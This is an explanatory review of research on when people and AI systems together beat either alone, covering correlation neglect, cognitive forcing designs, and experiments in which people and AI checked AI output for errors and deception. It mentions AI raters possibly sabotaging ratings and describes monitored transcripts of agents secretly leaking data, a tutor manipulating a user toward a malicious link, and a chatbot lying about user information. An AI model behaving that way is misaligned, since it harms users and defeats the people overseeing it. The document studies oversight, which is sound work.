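According to RSNA (2025), one of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since written an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol that argues more generally for a clear division of work between AI systems and radiologists. This experiment supports their view when the AI reports only probabilities. It is weaker evidence about tools that also show where to look, such as the one that helped radiologists in the MASAI breast screening trial.

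### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating overlapping sources as independent is called correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues model its effects in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their model, a person and an AI estimate a number, and each knows some of the equally informative clues in a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also knows. If the AI knows ten clues and the person knows six of them, λ is 0.6.

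The model measures ability by precision, which is one divided by the variance of the errors and grows in proportion to the number of clues. The person's clues have precision τ_H and the AI's have τ_A. What everyone knows before looking at any clues has precision τ_0. A person with correlation neglect weights each source by its precision, as if no clue appeared twice. The mean squared errors are then:

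person alone = 1 / (τ_0 + τ_H)

AI alone = 1 / (τ_0 + τ_A)

person with AI = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The term 1/T is the error the person would have if none of the clues overlapped. The other term is the extra error from overlap, which arises because the AI adds less new information and because the person counts the shared clues twice.

Setting the error of the person with AI equal to that of the person alone gives the augmentation threshold, the precision an AI needs before it helps the person:

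τ_aug = (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

If λ is below one half, this is negative, so even a weak AI helps. The automation threshold is the precision at which the AI alone catches up with the assisted person:

τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / 4λ

The team beats both its members only when the AI's precision lies between the two thresholds. With τ_0 = τ_H = 1, so that an AI with a precision of 1 is exactly as good as the person, the formulas give:

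| Overlap λ | AI starts to help the person | AI alone overtakes the team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | always helps | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | always helps | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 0.75 or more | no complementarity | no complementarity |

More overlap narrows the range at both ends because it increases the assisted person's error without changing the error of the person alone or the AI alone. The AI must therefore be better before it helps the person, and a smaller advantage over the person is enough for it to beat the team.

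The next table shows the mean squared errors for three AIs at an overlap of 0.6. The last column is for a person who correctly allows for the overlap.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

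The weakest AI makes the person slightly less accurate, although it has information the person lacks. With the middle one, the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The strongest AI is more accurate alone than with the person. If the person allowed for the overlap, the team would beat both of its members in all three rows.

Unlike the radiologists, the people in this model give the AI's clues full weight. If the person in the example gave them only a quarter of that weight, the error with the weakest AI would be 0.493, lower than when working alone. With the strongest AI it would be 0.451, higher than the 0.433 at full weight. Underweighting can therefore partly protect people from double counting. Training people to trust a weak AI more could make them less accurate, unless it also teaches them which evidence they share with the AI.

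Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays about the same as AI improves, because an AI that draws more clues from the same pool picks up clues the person has and clues they lack in steady proportions. They conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice if people don't get better at using AI. But this is true only if the AI's pool is large enough. Suppose a person has ten clues and the AI can only ever get ten, five of which the person also has. The AI can never become more precise than the person, but at this overlap of 0.5 it would need to be 1.41 times as precise to overtake the team. A person with enough information that the AI can't get remains useful even if they keep double counting.

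### Recording an answer first

In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer before they could form their own. People often stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so the researchers suggest showing the AI's answer only after the person has given their own.

Recording people's answers before they see the AI's preserves their independent judgment. A formula can then combine each person's first answer with the AI's, even if the person later changes their mind. Researchers can also count how many right answers people abandon. With such records, the hospital in the pulmonary embolism study could check whether its radiologists were rejecting fewer of the AI's findings because they had learned to recognise its errors or because they had stopped looking for them.

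Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't guarantee a better final decision. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues didn't benefit from the AI on average, even when they had first assessed every case without it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their opinion first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's first. The extra step also takes time, which may cancel out any time the AI saves.

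### Forcing people to think

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt automatic acceptance of the AI's advice. They may make people wait for the advice, ask for it or commit to an answer before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust the more effective designs less. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, so these designs may help least the people who are most inclined to copy the AI.

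Reducing over-reliance doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In the opening example, the human switched to the AI's answer in 47 of the 67 cases where only the human had been right, and in 150 of the 167 where only the AI was right. Suppose a forcing design reduces these switches to 27 and 120. The human now corrects 40 of the AI's errors, twice as many as before, but also rejects 30 more of its correct answers, so accuracy falls from 80.3% to 79.3%.

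Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found this kind of trade-off with a language model. They gave 400 people two difficult LSAT questions and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count. Participants answered, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made sure that good and bad advice were equally common, and tested three changes to the way people saw it:

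- a sentence reminding people to verify the advice
- highlighting on the words the model was least certain of
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it

The changes reduced over-reliance but generally also made people less willing to follow good advice. Only the reminder improved the balance between the two, and only on the LSAT questions. People took significantly longer to use the unstated answers. None of the changes significantly improved accuracy. Across all groups, people were right on 36% of the LSAT questions before the advice and 46% after it, although copying the advice every time would have got about 50% right.

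The reminder is easy to add, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it if they see it every day. Participants who wrongly followed or rejected the advice also tended to gain more confidence than those who chose correctly, so asking them afterwards how sure they were would not have exposed the mistakes.

Other recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce a biased AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on language-model errors in which forcing may have made automation bias worse. Forcing seems most useful where people accept nearly everything the AI says. In a small study of ChatGPT users in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people ended up agreeing with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 initially correct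 answers, so they had little under-reliance. But the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues already gave the AI too little weight, and forcing might make that worse.

### Making answers easier to check

People may accept an AI's wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. Checking a route drawn through a maze is much quicker than finding one, but checking a paragraph that argues for a diagnosis may take as long as making the diagnosis.

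This could explain why sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers while explanations made them rely on the model more. Readers can check a claim directly when a link takes them to the right passage, whereas a fluent argument gives them more text to evaluate. An AI could also show the evidence without its answer, which researchers have tried with people who check AI output.

Easier checks don't force anyone to reject good advice, so they avoid the main drawback of cognitive forcing. But they only work when someone can verify the answer quickly, which isn't possible for many medical judgements and forecasts.

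Checks also have to become faster as AI improves. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong on 20% of cases, a person catches one error per ten checks, or one every 20 minutes. If the AI is wrong on 2%, catching one error takes 200 minutes. Each check would have to take 12 seconds to bring that back to 20 minutes.

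## Experiments in which people and AI checked AI output

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely, so if raters miss a mistake, training can reward it.

Rating mistakes do more harm when raters share them with the AI than when they are random, because random mistakes favour no particular kind of answer and tend to average out. Suppose a model sometimes invents quotations, and raters check its answers with a similar model that usually accepts the invented quotations. The ratings will favour invented quotations, and collecting more ratings in the same way will only strengthen the habit. People who check AI output are therefore most useful where they catch errors that an AI checker would miss.

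Leaving all the checking to AI has its own risks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that future AI systems might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and that developers can't find out what people want in new situations without asking them. The alternative, which they call "amplified oversight", is to use AI to help people supervise AI.

Their study was the first of three linked experiments. Rishub Jain co-led it at Google DeepMind and then directed the other two through SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. The raters in all three came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

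### Fact-checking a chatbot's sentences

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority judgment served as the answer key.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the task. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%.

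The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human raters were right 75.1% of the time individually, and a majority vote of five or six of them was right on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the AI.)

The researchers then let the human vote decide the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The human vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The AI labeled the other 1,638 sentences and was right on about 92% of them. Using the human vote added about 30 correct labels and raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

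The 280 sentences needed about 1,500 ratings, or 50 for each correct label gained. Raters completed about 25 an hour, so each extra correct label took two hours of work. That might be worthwhile for a small set of important labels, but not for millions of routine ones.

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same data they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. However, a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI, and 62% worked again with new human ratings of the same sentences. The cut-off still needs to be tested on new sentences.

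### Showing evidence without a verdict

The AI might also help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This was far from certain, because on those sentences it was less accurate than they were. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group worked without help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output:

- its search results
- the evidence, meaning quotes it had selected from web pages
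- its reasoning about each claim
- its verdicts
- its confidence

The tenth group saw a simple debate, in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

Only the display of search results and evidence, without the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. The table compares this display with working alone and with a display that added the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

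| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence figure also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing a verdict alone may have had a similar, smaller effect, but the difference could be due to chance.

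Evidence can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, the AI might find a page with the correct date of a battle but misread the sentence it is checking. A rater who sees only the page can still reach the right answer, but one who also sees a confident argument for the wrong verdict may accept that verdict without checking the page.

The debate and the search results alone made little difference in either direction, so raters may have ignored them. This was a weak test of debate, because the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides and raters had twice as much text to read as with any other display.

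Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the over-reliance. Some raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but when the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters.

The case for showing evidence alone is promising but not yet strong. The researchers compared nine displays with one baseline, and the p-value for evidence alone was 0.023. A p-value that low could easily arise by chance in one of nine comparisons. Among raters with the bonus, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.4% with evidence, but the difference was not significant.

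### What changed with practice

These groups were too small for a good majority vote, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and using it for those sentences brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so the two-point improvement over 89.3% may reflect practice as well as the evidence.

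Raters seem to have improved with practice. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Some of this rise might have come from better raters returning, or from people seeing the same sentences again. The table shows the whole system's accuracy, depending on who decided the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| Who decided the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
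|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| First-round raters, without help | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, some of them practised | 91.3% |
| Practised raters, without help | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with the AI's full output | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference to practised raters. Showing them the full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The results in the last three rows are based on fewer ratings per sentence, so they aren't fully comparable with the 91.3%.

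Sending the AI's low-confidence cases to people helped in every round, even when the display was harmful. The best form of assistance depended on the raters. A display that tested well with new staff could become useless or harmful a few months later.

### Nine sources and a much smaller gain

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these results hold beyond fact-checking, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. Most of the questions tested knowledge, reading or reasoning. In those closest to oversight, people read transcripts from three datasets and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

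OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and 420 people together gave at least three answers to each. The researchers dropped one source of questions from the routing tests because the AI got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and 60% to test them.

On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human vote 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The researchers had planned the study to detect an effect as large as the one in the fact-checking study. They estimate that its statistical power to detect the gain they found was 5.4%, so an effect of that size would almost never have been significant. The result is compatible with a small gain, no gain or a small loss.

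The opportunity was 8.9%, so perfect selection could have reached about 78%. Combined with the two accuracies, this implies a φ of only about 0.3. Human and AI errors differed enough to make a gain possible, but the AI was so much more accurate that it was right in about three quarters of disagreements.

People also did no better than the AI on questions where its confidence was low. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident relative to other questions from the same source, it was right 37.7% of the time and the human vote 35.2%. In the fact-checking study, people were almost 11 points better than the AI on its low-confidence sentences, but here the low-confidence questions were mostly hard for both.

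### Confidence and deception

Xu and colleagues tested 39 ways of measuring or rescaling confidence on the suspicious-behaviour transcripts, and all of them had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. The best methods had reached about 0.8 on a mixed sample of 191 questions.

Much of the problem came from SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts of AI agents doing office work while trying to carry out a harmful side task, such as leaking private data. GPT-5-mini judged only 59% of these transcripts correctly, though its confidence was high. Some of its apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, which counted an agent as innocent if its side task failed. The key would therefore mark an AI wrong for correctly recognising a failed attempt at sabotage.

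The disagreements suggested that a routing rule might work better if it were based on the type of threat rather than on confidence. In one set of transcripts, people noticed when an AI tutor was manipulating a user into finding a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing suspicious links. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI noticed wrong payment amounts buried in routine work.

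Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions where the AI's main answer was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, but only the first increase was significant.

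The researchers interpret this difference as over-reliance. People often chose a suggested answer when the AI's main answer was wrong, but they were no less accurate on those questions than unaided people, so the suggestions may simply have given them little help there.

In the other kind of assistance, the AI divided each question into about nine smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts, such as identifying a politician from a chain of clues. The method failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The assisting AI divided the task into questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, but included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

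The raters without assistance may still have used AI, because the instructions allowed them to search with AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. If many used these tools, their errors would overlap more with GPT-5-mini's, and the study would underestimate what people could add on their own.

### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues took their 3,957 questions from eight sources and focused on oversight. Raters judged, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 416 raters gave 35,613 answers in July and August 2026. The AIs were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

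Sonnet scored 65.3%, only slightly better than the three-person groups, and oracle selection would have reached 78.0%. The potential gain is probably larger than in everyday use, because the researchers looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%.

On the test questions, human errors were also less correlated with AI errors (φ = 0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with Gemini's (φ = 0.60). People were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sources.

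Some of this difference arose because people were more cautious than Sonnet. On one type of robot instruction, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that people accepted. A developer could therefore get part of the benefit of human checking by making Sonnet more cautious. Compared with Gemini, people were better on unsafe tasks and about equally good on safe ones, which is stronger evidence that their abilities differed from the model's.

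### Fewer corrections with assistance

Shi and colleagues tested improved versions of the two methods from the earlier study. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence figures. In the other, Gemini divided the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Human groups | Accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Opportunity | φ |
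|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 12.7% | 0.39 |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 7.1% | 0.62 |
| Without help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 13.2% | 0.41 |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 8.0% | 0.68 |

(The φ values, and the opportunities for assisted groups, follow from the reported accuracies on all the questions.)

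With assistance, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Their own errors became about as correlated with the AI's as the two AIs' errors were with each other, so people largely lost their main advantage over a second AI.

The effect also appeared in safety decisions. Without help, people correctly rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for the robot. This rate fell to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

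In one conversation, a chatbot gave a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it said it had no information. All three unaided raters recognised the deception. Sonnet's suggestions included an argument that the chatbot had been truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the suggestions missed the deception. The suggestions also included the correct answer, but on the deception questions where Sonnet's top choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one.

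The subtasks often left people little to do. On questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

### How far these comparisons can be trusted

The comparisons between assisted and unassisted people are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in a separate study, and their records don't show random assignment. They also used a different model for each method, so the results can't show whether suggested answers work better than subtasks.

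The assistants also couldn't search the web, although the models that supplied the comparison answers for two of the sources could. Accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points when people saw Sonnet's suggestions, perhaps partly because Sonnet was weaker without web search.

Errors in the answer key could matter even more. The researchers required only 90% of a source's labels to be correct. If 10% were wrong and people made the same mistakes as the key, most of the 12.7% opportunity could in principle be cases where the AI was right. Wrong labels could also make assistance look worse than it is. When the AI is right and the key is wrong, a person who switches to the AI's answer appears to have abandoned a correct one.

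Even small decisions about the data changed the results. In an early version of the analysis, some questions had about seven unassisted answers but only three assisted ones. Assistance looked harmful because larger groups vote more accurately. In data from another source, subtasks looked helpful because the grading program rejected 26% of unassisted answers for their format but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. The researchers corrected both problems.

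### Routing rules that miss confident errors

Shi and colleagues also tested 260 combinations of question source, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-AI pair. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions. Even with this advantage, the combinations averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and the AI.

That benchmark is demanding because the better member can change from one source to the next, and nobody knows in advance which member will be better. The results look slightly better with one AI and one rule for all the test questions. A simple rule compared the agreement among Sonnet's five answers with the agreement among the three people, and chose the answer from whichever side agreed more. It scored 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone. This 0.9-point gain is complementarity, but it is less than a tenth of the 12-point gain available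 from oracle selection.

Many of the missed corrections involved errors that the AI made consistently. On unsafe robot tasks, people had the right answer in 39 cases where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule kept Sonnet's answer every time, even when all three people disagreed with it.

The researchers then tested dividing work by type of threat. They gave GPT-5.4-mini written rules based on the patterns Xu and colleagues had found and asked it to send each question to an AI or to people. Across the eight sources, this scored about one point lower on average than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped on deceptive messages but hurt on questions about culture. The patterns had looked clear in a few dozen disagreements but did not carry over to a new set of questions.

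### Why the first experiment did better

Routing gained 1.6 points in the fact-checking study, even before anyone saw evidence. At least four differences between the studies could explain why gains were smaller in the others.

First, the fact-checking study had only one task, so a confidence of 60% meant roughly the same thing for every sentence, and one cut-off could work for all of them. In the later studies, people could do better than the model on questions from one source and worse on questions from another, even when the model's confidence was the same. For example, Shi and colleagues found that when a model's five answers disagreed, people usually did better than the model on questions about culture but worse on puzzles.

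Second, the AI's confidence was informative, and the cases it was unsure about weren't as hard for people. A rater with a search engine can often check a sentence about fertiliser or vitamin C whether or not the AI is sure about it. Detecting sabotage in a long transcript is different, and the AI was often confidently wrong on that task.

Third, more people voted on each item than in the later studies, which mostly had three answers per question. In the round with evidence, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. If the system had used individual ratings instead of the majority vote, it would have scored about 89.8% instead of 91.3%.

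Fourth, the best display in the first study gave people evidence to judge for themselves, while the displays in later studies included suggested answers. No later study tested evidence alone, so it's unclear whether this would help people detect deception. A website can't show whether an AI agent was hiding something. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, though the choice of passages could steer people towards the AI's view.

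Only one of the explanations, the form of assistance, rests on a comparison within a single study. The others rest on comparisons between studies that also used different models, raters and questions. The first study had another advantage because it chose its cut-off on its test data, while the later ones set their routing rules on separate questions.

### Expert reviewers

Specialists might do much better than the raters in these studies. The human vote in the study by Xu and colleagues was right on 44% of graduate-level science questions, which is weak evidence of what a chemist would notice. But specialists may share more training and sources with the AI, and their time costs more.

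*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI and 3.4% for two humans. The experts judged that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct.

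This suggests that an AI reviewer can add useful criticisms to a human panel, and that an all-AI panel would repeat itself more. But the panels reviewed scientists' papers, not AI output. Finding different problems is also easier than settling a disagreement, because a panel can keep every valid criticism without choosing between its members.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested experts who score sleep recordings for arousals, which are brief awakenings. Experts who worked with an AI's output usually didn't beat the AI alone at identifying individual arousals. They often did better at counting them when they used the AI as a quality check and could see how it had reached its results.

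These results are compatible because errors can cancel in a count. An expert who misses five arousals and marks five false ones makes ten errors but gets the total right. If doctors need only the total, the team may be worth having even though it is worse at finding individual events. Individual experts adopted between 10% and 78% of the improvement the AI offered, and some accepted its false alarms.

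Neither study shows how experts would do at checking the work of current AI models. The models in the three Prolific studies are no longer among the strongest, and newer models may make fewer errors for people to catch. Jain and colleagues expect such experiments to become harder to run, because researchers need reliable answers to score the results and experts may no longer be able to supply those answers. Researchers could insert known errors into AI output and count how many the experts find, although real errors may be harder to spot.
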